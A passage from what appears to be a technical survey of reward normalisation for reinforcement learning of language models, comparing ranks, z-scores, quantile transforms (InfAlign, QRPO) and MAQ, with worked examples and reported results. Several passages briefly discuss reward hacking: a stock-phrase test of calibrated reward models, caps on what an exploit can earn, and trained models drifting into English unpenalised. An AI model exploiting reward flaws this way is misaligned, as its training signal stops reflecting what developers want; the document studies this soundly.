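*Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) warns that extreme fitness values can stop the search too early or make it numerically unstable. It therefore uses fitness shaping, which replaces each fitness with an order-preserving function of it, and functions of the rank worked best in its tests. In *Natural Evolution Strategies*, Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011) give the theoretical reason for using only ranks, which is that the algorithm then behaves identically under any increasing function of the fitness, such as its logarithm or cube. The values they assign to the ranks emphasise the best candidates.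 For a population of five, the values are 0.44, 0.08, −0.12, −0.20 and −0.20. They report that the exact choice was not crucial and that values rising linearly with rank would also work.

Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI brought the technique to deep reinforcement learning in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where they trained networks to play games and control robots. They replaced the returns with their ranks before each update to remove the influence of outliers and to make the search less likely to settle early in a poor local optimum.

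Implementations usually centre the ranks. The library lagom, for example, turns scores of 3, 14 and 1 into 0, 0.5 and −0.5. GOPO's advantages are these centred ranks multiplied by 4. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) instead gives the formula rank/N − 0.5, with the highest score ranked N. These values average 1/(2N) rather than zero, which hardly matters in a large population but amounts to 0.1 in a group of five.

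The same invariance holds for reward components. Ranks don't change if a developer adds a constant to every score for a prompt, so they need no reference reward. Apart from rounding, they also don't change if the developer first applies LSC, a sigmoid, or the power transforms that made GRPO's training collapse in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

Evolution strategies rank the whole population once per update. GOPO ranks each prompt's group separately, so it magnifies small differences when a group's scores are nearly equal, as z-scores do.

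### Does preference training teach order better than distance?

Choi and colleagues argue that ranks match what a reward model learns, because its training data record which of two responses people preferred but not by how much. A score difference may therefore have a reliable sign but a biased size, and GRPO uses the size.

*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) also argues that the Bradley–Terry loss lets scores grow without limit unless large scores are penalized. When the preferred response leads by δ points, the loss is log(1 + e^(−δ)). Its slope, sigmoid(δ) − 1, is negative for every finite δ, so training can always lower the loss by widening the gap.

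This is true of a single pair with a single label, but not of pairs on which people disagree. If a share p of people prefer the first response, the average loss is lowest at

δ = log(p/(1 − p))

which is 1.10 for p = 0.75. The distance is then an estimate of the preference odds, and discarding it loses information. In practice most pairs have only one label, and a large model can fit each label too closely, so its scores may well be too far apart. Fu and colleagues found that their reward model's preference probabilities tracked an independent judge's up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points. On that evidence, small and moderate distances carry information, and large ones carry much less.

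Two responses with nearly equal scores are ranked in a nearly random order, because a small error in either score can reverse their order. Suppose the errors in the two scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the true gap between the scores is 0.2, the order is wrong 39% of the time. If the gap is 3, the order is wrong about once in 90,000 cases. Ranks give both pairs the same gap if the two responses in each pair are next to each other in the order.

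In the running example, ranking exaggerates a small difference. On component A, response 1 leads response 4 by 0.2 points, so people would prefer it about 55% of the time. Response 5 lies between them, so ranking turns this lead into two places, which outweighs response 4's one-place lead on component B. Response 1 wins the group mostly because of a difference that people would barely notice. With separate z-scores, response 4 came first because its 0.37 lead on component B outweighed response 1's 0.13 lead on component A.

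Tests of reward models suggest that they often rank outputs in the wrong order. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several models' rankings of translations with human judgements. Across five sets of ordinary translations, its Bradley–Terry model put 58% to 66% of pairs in the right order, against 36% to 44% for random scores. Random scores fall below 50% because the test also requires a model to recognise ties. On a set of difficult sentences with idioms and slang, the Bradley–Terry model's figure was 59%.

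Replacing scores with ranks helps most when a group contains a few implausibly extreme scores and the rest are clearly separated. It helps least when most responses are about equally good, which becomes more likely as training makes a model's outputs more uniform.

### GOPO against GRPO

Choi and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each training step used 128 prompts with eight responses per prompt, and the learning rate was 10⁻⁶. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR), open-ended chat (UltraChat), and following instructions with checkable constraints, such as avoiding commas (IFEval). The scores came from open reward models.

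GPT-5 then compared responses from the GOPO and GRPO models after the same number of training steps. It chose a winner on each of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the response that won a majority of these criteria won the comparison. The table summarises GOPO's win rates over eight or ten checkpoints and three sampling temperatures.

| Model | Task | Average win rate | Lowest and highest |
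|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | TL;DR | 0.55 | 0.51, 0.62 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | UltraChat | 0.51 | 0.47, 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B | TL;DR | 0.53 | 0.46, 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | UltraChat | 0.53 | 0.47, 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | TL;DR | 0.57 | 0.52, 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | UltraChat | 0.53 | 0.46, 0.59 |

GOPO's advantage is small, and more consistent for summaries than for chat. Choi and colleagues write that whenever training stops, the GOPO model will tie or win, but their results include some losses. For example, the final 4-billion-parameter model won only 49% of the TL;DR comparisons at the highest temperature. The confidence intervals come from generating responses with several random seeds, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

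On IFEval, the best GOPO checkpoints of the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored higher than GRPO's at every temperature and came earlier in training. Code checks IFEval answers, so this result doesn't depend on a judge model.

GOPO also had a higher average reward on held-out prompts throughout training, and it reached GRPO's best value in roughly half the steps. The 8-billion-parameter model reached it at step 100 of 200 on TL;DR and at step 125 on UltraChat, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model at step 250 of 500 on TL;DR. When GPT-5 compared the GOPO models from these steps with the final GRPO models, GOPO won 50% to 53% of the time, so the two methods produced responses of about equal quality at equal reward.

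### How much of the gain is a larger step?

GOPO's advantages are larger than GRPO's. The whole numbers from 1 to G have a variance of (G² − 1)/12, and GOPO spaces them 4/(G − 1) apart, so the variance of its advantages is

(16/(G − 1)²) × (G² − 1)/12 = 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1))

GRPO's advantages have a variance of 1 if the standard deviation divides by G. GOPO's variance is 4 for groups of two, 1.71 for groups of eight and 1.51 for groups of sixteen, and it approaches 1.33 as groups grow. If GRPO divides by G − 1 instead, the variance of its advantages is below 1, and GOPO's variance for groups of eight is 1.96 times as large as GRPO's.

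Choi and colleagues prove that the random part of the gradient grows accordingly if the gradients of different responses are uncorrelated. With eight responses, its expected squared length is 1.71 times that under GRPO, so its typical length is about 1.31 times as large. They add that the KL divergence produced by a small step grows with the square of the step's length, and they cite the KL curves from their TL;DR runs as showing this steeper rise.

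So part of GOPO's lead may come from changing the model more per step. Both methods used the same learning rate, and the win rates compare them after equal numbers of steps, not at equal KL divergence. For the larger models, training stopped when the GOPO model reached a KL limit, and going by the paper's analysis, the GRPO model had probably changed less by then. We would also expect the near-equal quality at equal reward if GOPO changed the model in much the same way as GRPO, but faster.

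In 2011, Wierstra and colleagues required the absolute values of the shaped fitnesses to add up to 1, so that the choice of shape would not effectively change the learning rate. The equivalent test for GOPO would be to divide its advantages by 1.31, or multiply GRPO's by 1.31, and then compare the models at equal KL divergence.

The effect of such a constant depends on the optimiser. Most language-model training uses variants of Adam, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a constant factor mostly cancels. But the KL penalty in the loss keeps its fixed weight, so with Adam the larger advantages would mainly weaken the penalty relative to the reward term, and the KL divergence would rise faster.

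The benefit of ranks is that they spread the update more evenly across the group. In a group of eight, the best response accounts for 22% of the total absolute advantage under GOPO, while a single outlier accounts for 50% under z-scores. Choi and colleagues also expect ranks to be steadier in large groups. They prove that GOPO's gradient is never longer than 2C, where C is the largest gradient of a single response, and that their bound for GRPO grows with √(log G), where G is the group size. However, GRPO's advantages have a mean square of 1, so their average absolute value is at most 1, and its gradient is never longer than C in a group of any size.

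### The same ranks at GRPO's scale

Niu and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), comes close to providing the missing test. For tasks without checkable answers, it replaces each score with

(G − rank)/(G − 1)

Replacing scores with their ranks gives the best response in the group 1 and the worst 0, with the others evenly spaced between them. GRPO then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation as usual. The result is GOPO's advantages divided by their standard deviation, so the best of eight responses gets 1.53 instead of 2. Any gain over raw scores must therefore come from the even spacing.

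Niu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on writing tasks with two reward models. Before this training, the model scored 70.9 on WritingBench. With the first reward model, GRPO reached 72.9 on raw scores and 73.6 on ranks. With the second, it reached 73.1 on raw scores and 74.7 on ranks. Ranks helped in every writing domain with both reward models, but by less than two points overall, so the even spacing of ranks seems to help modestly.

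Niu and colleagues also argue that ranks stabilise training because a score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives raw scores and ranks the same variance, so that bound no longer applies. Ranks still limit how much one response can contribute to the update.

### Ranking by correctness, then length, then quality

For mathematics and logic problems, RLRR combines three components in one ranking without adding them. Correct responses rank above incorrect ones. Correct responses are then grouped by length into bins of 2,048 tokens, with shorter bins ranked higher, and a reward model orders the responses within each bin. A correct response of 2,000 tokens therefore ranks above a correct one of 2,100 tokens, however much higher the reward model scores the longer one, while correct responses of 2,100 and 4,000 tokens are ordered only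 by their reward model scores.

Such an ordering needs no common scale or weights, but it allows no trade-offs, because no gain on a lower-priority component can make up for any loss on a higher-priority one. Binning lengths softens this by treating small differences as ties. In an ablation, dropping the length rule left average accuracy almost unchanged (47.2% against 47.1%) and made responses 5% longer.

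Niu and colleagues then add a rank bonus to the right-or-wrong score:

reward = correctness + 0.1 × tanh(G/rank − 1)

For eight responses, the bonuses from best to worst are 0.100, 0.100, 0.093, 0.076, 0.054, 0.032, 0.014 and 0. The paper describes this curve as strongly favouring the top ranks, but it barely separates the first three. The bonus matters most when all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong. Plain GRPO gets no training signal from such a group. With the bonus, the rewards differ only by rank, and dividing by the standard deviation scales these small differences up to a standard deviation of one.

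An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 65.9% on eight mathematics benchmarks when trained with this reward, against 62.9% with GRPO, and used 23% fewer tokens. A smaller model gained 2.0 points. In a separate test of group size on the smaller model, the reward beat GRPO by 1.0 point with eight responses per prompt and tied with it at sixteen. Responses in a larger group are less likely to all get the same score, so GRPO wastes fewer groups.

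One of their ablations raises doubts about how much the ranking helps. It kept correct responses above incorrect ones but put responses with the same correctness in random order. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 36.3% for GRPO, 37.5% with the random order and 38.0% with the reward model's order. About 70% of the gain over GRPO therefore didn't depend on the reward model's judgments of quality.

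A further rule in RLRR may explain this. It raises the advantage of any correct response to at least −0.001 and lowers that of any incorrect one to at most 0.001. If all eight responses in a group are correct, a random ranking gives about half of them positive advantages and the rule raises the rest to almost zero, so the update makes correct responses more likely overall. If all eight are incorrect, the same rule makes them less likely, even though the ranking is random.

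RLRR merges the components into one order before it computes any reward, and GOPO has only one component. Neither set of experiments tests the running example's sum of separately ranked components.

### Reward models that compare the whole group

If only the order matters, a reward model can read all the responses together and output their order directly. Niu and colleagues trained such a model on ranked lists, and it reads four responses at a time. With its ranks, the writing score was 81.3, compared with 74.7 using ranks from the better of the two conventional reward models. That improvement from a better order is more than four times the gain from switching that conventional model's scores to ranks, which changes only their spacing.

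Yang and colleagues found the same for translation. When Gemini 2.5 Pro scored candidate translations all together instead of one at a time, the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from 56% to 70% on average, and from 51% to 89% on the difficult sentences. A model scoring translations separately often gave several the same top mark, so GRPO treated them as equal.

Their own 7-billion-parameter model writes a comparison of the candidates, ranks them, and then assigns scores that follow the ranking. Its average accuracy was 64%, compared with 62% for their Bradley–Terry model. On the difficult sentences, it reached 74%, compared with 59% for the Bradley–Terry model.

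Yang and colleagues then trained a translation model with GRPO, using several reward models. A judge model scored its translations from English into seven languages.

| Reward used in training | Judge's score, English into seven languages |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65.7 |
| Bradley–Terry model | 64.9 |
| Judge model scoring one translation at a time | 8.2 |
| Model scoring the group together | 83.9 |

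Models trained with the Bradley–Terry model or with the judge model that scored translations separately tended to answer in English when the prompt asked for another language. Neither reward model penalised this. Replacing their scores with ranks would not have corrected the error, because a response in the wrong language that scores highest also ranks first.

Scoring the whole group also has limits. Accuracy may fall when a group is larger than those the reward model was trained on. Writing out a comparison takes longer than computing a single score. If every translation in a group is bad, the least bad one still gets a high score. Yang and colleagues suggest correcting this by adding an absolute measure of quality.

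## Quantiles against a reference distribution

Ranking within a group compares each response with the model's other current responses, so the best one always gets the top value, however good or bad the group is. A quantile transform uses a fixed comparison set. A reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, answers the same prompt many times, and the reward is the share of those answers that score no higher:

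q(x, y) = P(r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y)), with y′ sampled from the reference model π₀

A quantile of 0.8 means the response scores at least as high as 80% of the reference answers. Training starts from the reference model, so the average quantile starts at 0.5 and can rise towards 1 as the model improves. If no scores tie, this average is also the model's win rate against the reference model, with the reward model as judge.

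A response has to be compared with others to the same prompt, because score levels differ between prompts. For this reason, *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) rejects a pool of past scores from many prompts and instead samples 25 responses per prompt from the model in training. Each response gets the value (rank + 1)/26, with ranks from 0 to 24. These values are within-group ranks rather than quantiles against a reference distribution, so their average is always 0.5.

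The quantile is closely related to PAR, which averages sigmoid(r − r_ref) over the reference responses. As the sigmoid's temperature approaches zero, each term becomes 1 if r is above r_ref and 0 if it is below, so the average becomes the quantile.

### Why every component gets the same distribution

For a given prompt, let F(s) be the share of reference responses that score s or less, so a response with score s has quantile F(s). Suppose F is continuous and strictly increasing. Then for every a between 0 and 1, exactly one score s_a has F(s_a) = a. A reference response has a quantile of at most a exactly when its score is at most s_a, which happens with probability F(s_a) = a. The quantiles of reference responses are therefore uniformly distributed on [0, 1].

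The proof doesn't depend on the shape of F, so a heavy-tailed preference score and a bunched length score both become uniform, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.29. Z-scores equalise only the mean and the standard deviation. Like a rank, the quantile stays the same under any strictly increasing transform of the raw score, as Balashankar, Sun and colleagues prove in *InfAlign* (2025). But the quantiles are uniform only for the reference model's responses. Once training changes the model, components that improve at different speeds have different distributions again.

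### Estimating a quantile from ten samples

In practice the trainer samples n reference responses to each prompt, counts how many score no higher than the new response, and divides by n. The estimate therefore moves in steps of 1/n. Suppose the reference model answers the prompt of the running example ten times, with these scores:

- component A: −1.5, −0.9, −0.6, −0.3, −0.05, 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4
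- component B: 0.1, 0.3, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.7, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95

| Response | Component A | Quantile of A | Component B | Quantile of B | Sum | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | +1.06 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −1.43 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | +0.12 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 | +0.75 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.50 |

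Response 3 would get the same quantile on component A with a score of 1.5 or 300, because every score above the best reference answer becomes 1. Lowering response 2's preference score to −100 reduces its quantile by only 0.1. The two components have nearly equal standard deviations (0.33 and 0.32). Response 1 wins, as it did with ranks, but by a smaller margin. On component A, it is now a fifth of the scale above response 4, compared with half the scale under ranking.

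Even that lead is uncertain. It exists because two of the ten reference scores, −0.05 and 0.05, happen to lie between the two responses. If neither had, response 4 would have come first. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, give the standard error of the estimate as

√(q(1 − q)/n)

For a response at the reference median, the standard error of the estimated quantile is 0.16 with ten reference responses and 0.05 with a hundred. Balashankar and colleagues give a bound that covers all responses to a prompt at once. With 95% probability, no estimate is wrong by more than 0.43 with ten reference responses, or 0.14 with a hundred.

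The standard error shrinks near the top of the distribution, but with ten reference responses the estimated quantile can only change in steps of 0.1. A response at the true 95th percentile beats all ten 60% of the time and gets a quantile of 1, the same as a response at the 99th percentile usually gets.

Predicting the distribution takes less compute than sampling it. Wang and colleagues trained two models to choose a reference reward, one to predict the mean score and one to predict the standard deviation. These predictions would also give a quantile for any score if the scores were normally distributed. When the scores aren't normal, the quantiles in the tails are wrong. In the earlier example, where 10% of the reference responses were refusals scoring five points lower, a response in the top 0.6% would get a quantile of only 0.95.

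### InfAlign: calibrate, then transform

Balashankar and colleagues at Google call the quantile transform "reward calibration" and use it as the first of three steps. For each prompt, they sample 100 reference responses and compute the quantile q of a response's reward among the reference rewards, counting a tie as half a win. Second, they apply an increasing function Φ to q. Third, they train on Φ(q) using PPO with a KL penalty.

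Their main theorem concerns the model that this training would reach at its optimum. As in the derivation of LSC, that model writes a response with probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp(Φ(q(x, y))/β)

where β is the KL weight. Under the reference model q is uniform, so under the optimal model it has the density

exp(Φ(u)/β) / ∫₀¹ exp(Φ(t)/β) dt

This formula includes neither the reward model nor the reference model, and the density determines both the win rate against the reference model and the KL divergence from it. With Φ(u) = u and β = 0.1, for example, the optimal model beats the reference model in 90% of comparisons at a KL divergence of 1.30 nats, whatever the reward and reference models are. A developer can therefore compare curves and KL weights by numerical integration before training anything.

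The theorem assumes that no two responses tie and that each response has negligible probability. The more important restriction is that the reward model's own scores determine which response wins. A reward model that gave each response a fixed random score would produce the same 90%, so the theorem describes how strongly training follows the scores, not whether the scores are right.

### A second curve for best-of-n sampling

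Developers sometimes sample N responses from a finished model and show the user only the one with the highest reward. This multiplies the probability density of a response at quantile u of the model's own reward distribution by N × u^(N−1). One excellent response in N is enough, so the model's average response doesn't need to be good.

The choice of Φ, the curve applied to the quantile u, can prepare the model for best-of-n sampling. Balashankar and colleagues show that the straight line Φ(u) = u is optimal when users see a single sample, and that log u is nearly as good. For best-of-4 sampling, both do worse than a numerically optimised curve, which exp(10u) almost matches. Under exp(10u), a rise in u from 0.9 to 1 increases the transformed reward about 55 times as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

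For safety, the worst of N responses matters, because an attacker may resample until the model gives a harmful answer. The transform for this case is −exp(−10u), which reverses the curve and rewards improvement mainly at the bottom. The right steepness depends on N, with exp(5u) working better for best-of-2 and exp(10u) for best-of-4.

The experiments used PaLM-2 S models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on Reddit summaries. The larger PaLM-2 M, which agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time, judged the results. Compared with the best competing method, the exponential curves raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries, and the worst-of-4 win rate for harmlessness by up to 5%. With the straight line and a single sample, the method beat its competitors on helpfulness and harmlessness and did about as well on summaries. It also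 matched the single-sample win rate of a restricted version of GRPO that drew all its samples from the fixed starting model.

They added a stock phrase, such as "Sure" for helpfulness, to the preferred responses in the training data and to the rejected responses in the test data. Calibrated reward models were more accurate on this test than uncalibrated ones, which they present as evidence that calibration reduces reward hacking. But a quantile transform never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt, so it can't correct a wrong preference by itself. The improvement may come from training a separate model on the calibrated scores.

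### QRPO: an exact constant from uniformity

Matrenok and colleagues use the uniform distribution for a different purpose. GRPO and PPO need fresh samples from the model throughout training. Cheaper methods learn from a fixed dataset, and the best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It needs pairs because of the normalising constant in the optimal model:

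β × log(π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) = r(x, y) − β × log Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses. If Z(x) were known, the trainer could compute the right-hand side for any single response and fit the model to it by ordinary regression. Subtracting one response's equation from another's removes Z(x), which is why DPO works with pairs.

Estimating Z(x) by sampling is hopeless for raw scores, because rare high scores dominate the average. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues find that it would take about e¹⁰⁰ samples per prompt, a 44-digit number. With quantiles, the average is an integral over a uniform variable:

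Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) replaces the reward r with its quantile under the reference policy, which makes the partition function the same for every prompt. It then minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation for the optimal KL-regularised policy.

For β = 0.1, Z is 2,203 and β log Z is 0.77. The regression raises the probability of responses whose quantile exceeds 0.77 and lowers the probability of the others. A response with a quantile of 1 should become ten times as likely as under the reference model, and one with a quantile of 0.5 should become a fifteenth as likely. With β = 0.01, the threshold rises to 0.95.

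The constant is exact only when the quantiles are exact. An estimate from n reference responses takes the values 0, 1/n, …, 1 with equal probability, and the average of exp(q/β) over these values is larger than the integral. For β = 0.1, the target probabilities therefore add up to about 1.4 instead of 1 with ten reference responses, and to 5 with one. Raising the estimate by 0.1 also multiplies a response's target probability by 2.7, so noise in the estimate matters more here than in GRPO.

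### The experiments with QRPO

Matrenok and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two datasets, using scores from ArmoRM, an open reward model. They compared QRPO with DPO, with SimPO (a DPO variant that corrects for length) and with REBEL, which fits the difference between the raw scores of two responses. They did 225 training runs per method. The table gives length-controlled percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

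| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 |

QRPO came first or tied for first everywhere, though with Mistral its lead over SimPO was at most 0.4 points. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, the Llama model passed 20.9% of tests before training, 30.2% after DPO and 32.7% after QRPO.

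These results are stronger evidence for QRPO as a whole than for its quantile transform, because the competing methods also use a different loss and no run tested a raw or z-scored reward in the same regression. The best QRPO models used three reference responses per prompt on UltraFeedback but only one on Magpie-Air. With one reference response, the quantile is either 0 or 1, so a finer scale can't explain the gains on Magpie-Air.

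More reference responses helped when the training responses came from the reference model, because the reference sample is dense where those scores lie. Magpie-Air's responses came from a stronger model and mostly scored near or above the top of the reference sample, where extra reference responses helped little.

QRPO models also showed less length bias than DPO and SimPO models. REBEL models did too, so the improvement probably comes from using ArmoRM's scores directly, since ArmoRM was trained to resist length bias.

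### Apertus and its successor

The Swiss AI Initiative, which also supported the research on QRPO, used it to align its open Apertus models at both 8 and 70 billion parameters (*Apertus*, 2025). The developers sampled ten reference responses per prompt and divided the KL weight by response length, which gave an average weight of about 0.03. At that weight the threshold is 0.89, so at first only responses with an estimated quantile of 0.9 or 1 gained probability.

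Apertus also had two sources of reward. An open reward model scored responses to ordinary prompts, and a judge model rated responses to controversial prompts from 1 to 9 for their agreement with a charter of Swiss constitutional values. The quantile put both on the same scale, so the developers could use one KL weight for both. But each prompt had only one kind of score, so they never had to add the two. In their ablations, QRPO and DPO did about equally well at 8 billion parameters, and QRPO did better at 70 billion.

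*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a switch from QRPO to DPO. The model writes 8 or 12 responses to a prompt, a judge model scores them, and the trainer pairs the best with the worst. The DPO stage raised the average over the development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger one. These gains are relative to the models before DPO, so they don't show whether QRPO would have done better or worse.

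### When the model outgrows its reference

A fixed comparison set makes progress visible, but it distinguishes responses less well as the model improves. Suppose training with Φ(u) = u and β = 0.1 reaches its optimum, where the average quantile is 0.9. If the trainer estimates quantiles from ten reference responses, 49% of the model's responses beat all ten and get exactly 1. In a group of eight, about four responses tie at the top, and the reward no longer distinguishes them.

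Like a clipping bound, this ceiling limits what an exploit can earn, and it also leaves real improvements beyond the reference set unrewarded.

Matrenok and colleagues suggest training in rounds and replacing the reference model with the latest model after each one. The same response then gets a lower reward. After one round at β = 0.1, a response at quantile 0.95 of the old reference is at quantile 0.61 of the new one. Replacing the reference at every step would make the quantile a rank against the current model, with no fixed standard.

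They also show that N rounds at KL weight β reach the same model as one round at β/N. Their proof assumes that the reward stays the same between rounds, but quantiles change whenever the reference does, so the equivalence fails. Refreshing the reference between rounds therefore moves the model further than the formula suggests. Two rounds at β = 0.1 would put the average response at quantile 0.989 of the original reference, compared with 0.95 for one round at β = 0.05.

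### Scores that tie

The uniformity proof assumes continuous scores. A pass-or-fail check has only two possible scores, so the rule for ties determines how much more reward a pass gets than a fail.

| Rule for ties | Pass | Fail | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every tie as a win (QRPO) | 1 | 1 − p | p |
| Count a tie as half a win (InfAlign) | 1 − p/2 | (1 − p)/2 | 0.5 |

When correct solutions are rare, counting ties as wins gives them almost no advantage over wrong ones. If 1% of the reference responses solve a problem, a correct solution scores only 0.01 more than a wrong one, and if none of the ten sampled responses solves it, both score 1. If ties count as half wins, the difference is always 0.5.

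Ties also cause a problem for QRPO, because its constant Z assumes that quantiles are uniformly distributed. When every reference response fails, a failing response gets a quantile of 1, and for β = 0.1 the regression target makes it ten times as likely. For scores with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues give a separate formula that estimates Z for each prompt by counting how often each value occurs. In this case, the formula's target keeps the failing response's probability unchanged. The Apertus developers avoided most ties by averaging the judge's marks from 1 to 9, weighted by the probability that the judge assigned to each, which gives a nearly continuous score.

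### Quantiles of several components

Balashankar and colleagues trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and summary quality separately, and Matrenok and colleagues also used one reward at a time. Neither paper tested a sum of quantiles like the one in the running example.

*UC-MOA* (2025) uses percentiles to choose between weightings of several reward components, not to add the components. Each of its preference profiles has a utility function that combines a response's component scores into one number. For each profile, the method computes the percentile of that number against a reference dataset or the current batch, then assigns the response to the profile with the highest percentile. The method therefore chooses a profile where the response's utility of 40 exceeds 90% of the dataset over one where its utility of 100 exceeds only 60%. The dataset mixes prompts, so an easy prompt can raise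 the percentile under every profile.

Adding the components' separate quantiles works in GRPO and PPO without further changes, but it invalidates QRPO's constant Z, because a sum of uniform variables is generally not uniform. For the average of two components and β = 0.1, Z is 2,203 if the components always agree, 869 if they are independent, and 148 if one is always the reverse of the other. A developer can restore uniformity by also computing the total for each reference response and taking the quantile of the new response's total among them. The separate quantiles then determine how much each component counts, and the final quantile fixes the scale on which the KL weight acts.

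## Transforms that keep part of the magnitude

Evenly spaced ranks, such as those of Choi and colleagues, give a narrow lead and a huge one the same gap. Several 2026 methods keep the order of the responses and some of the distance between them. They differ most in how they treat a large gap at the top of a group, which may come from a rare success or a reward-model error.

### Magnitude-Aware Quantile normalisation

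Bai and colleagues work at the Chinese company Meituan, where they trained the language model LongCat-Flash with a method called RDPO. Its first step, Magnitude-Aware Quantile (MAQ) normalisation, handles each component and each group separately. The trainer sorts the G scores from lowest to highest and computes a compressed gap between each pair of neighbours:

gapⱼ = log(1 + (rⱼ₊₁ − rⱼ)/(β × IQR))

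The interquartile range (IQR) is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the component over the whole batch, and β is a positive constant. The formula is almost linear for gaps much smaller than β × IQR, and for larger gaps it grows only logarithmically. The trainer then places the responses on a scale from 0 to 1, spaced in proportion to the compressed gaps. It converts each position u into an advantage Φ⁻¹(u), the z-score below which a share u of a normal distribution lies, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28.

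Suppose that β × IQR is 1 for component A of the running example. Its sorted scores are −1.0, −0.1, 0.0, 0.1 and 3.0.

| Gap between responses | Size | Share of the range, raw | Share of the range, MAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.9 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The lowest and highest responses can't be at exactly 0 and 1, because Φ⁻¹ is infinite there. Bai and colleagues don't state which endpoints they use, so the calculations here assume 1/(2G) and 1 − 1/(2G), which are 0.1 and 0.9 for five responses. These are the endpoints of the "rankit", one of four standard rules for turning ranks into normal scores listed in *The Sequential Normal Scores Transformation* (2017). Under the other three, the top response in a group of five would get between 0.97 and 1.18 instead of 1.28.

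With endpoints of 0.1 and 0.9, the five sorted scores become −1.28, −0.43, −0.33, −0.24 and 1.28. The next table adds component B, assuming its β × IQR is 0.3.

| Response | Component A | MAQ value of A | Component B | MAQ value of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.24 | 0.8 | +0.74 | +0.50 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −1.28 | 0.6 | +0.10 | −1.18 |
| 3 | 3.0 | +1.28 | 0.2 | −1.28 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −0.43 | 0.9 | +1.28 | +0.85 |
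| 5 | 0.0 | −0.33 | 0.5 | −0.22 | −0.56 |

Response 4 comes first, as it did with separate z-scores. Ranks put response 1 first, mostly because of its tiny lead over response 4 on component A. MAQ shrinks that lead to 0.19, less than response 4's lead of 0.54 on component B.

MAQ resists outliers but isn't immune to them. If response 3 scores 300 instead of 3, its advantage stays at 1.28, but the other four advantages now lie between −1.28 and −0.83. They still span 0.45, compared with 0.01 under z-scores. Response 3 overtakes response 1 for second place, as it did with z-scores, but responses 2 and 5 keep their order, which they didn't with z-scores.

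### What β controls

As β shrinks, MAQ approaches even spacing, and as β grows, it approaches the raw spacing. The table shows the advantages on component A for three values of β × IQR.

| β × IQR | Response 2 | Response 4 | Response 5 | Response 1 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.28 | −0.41 | −0.08 | +0.25 | +1.28 |
| 1 | −1.28 | −0.43 | −0.33 | −0.24 | +1.28 |
| 100 | −1.28 | −0.58 | −0.52 | −0.46 | +1.28 |

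Bai and colleagues give no value for β. For any β, adding a constant to a component doesn't change the result, because the gaps and the IQR stay the same. Multiplying the component by a positive number doesn't change it either, because both scale by the same factor. Applying an increasing curve such as a sigmoid to the component would change the result, but not the component's ranks.

The batch IQR also depends on how much the average score varies between prompts. For a preference score, this variation widens the IQR and moves MAQ towards the raw spacing, even though the differences within each group do not change.

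MAQ keeps only the relative distances between scores within a group. The trainer divides the gaps by their sum, so the lowest advantage is the same in every group, and so is the highest. Like z-scores and ranks, MAQ therefore magnifies small differences when a group's scores are nearly equal.

### Ties and zero ranges

Many components in Bai and colleagues' training run produce ties. Correctness is mostly scored as right or wrong. The length score is 1 for any response no longer than the starting model's average successful answer, and falls quadratically beyond that length.

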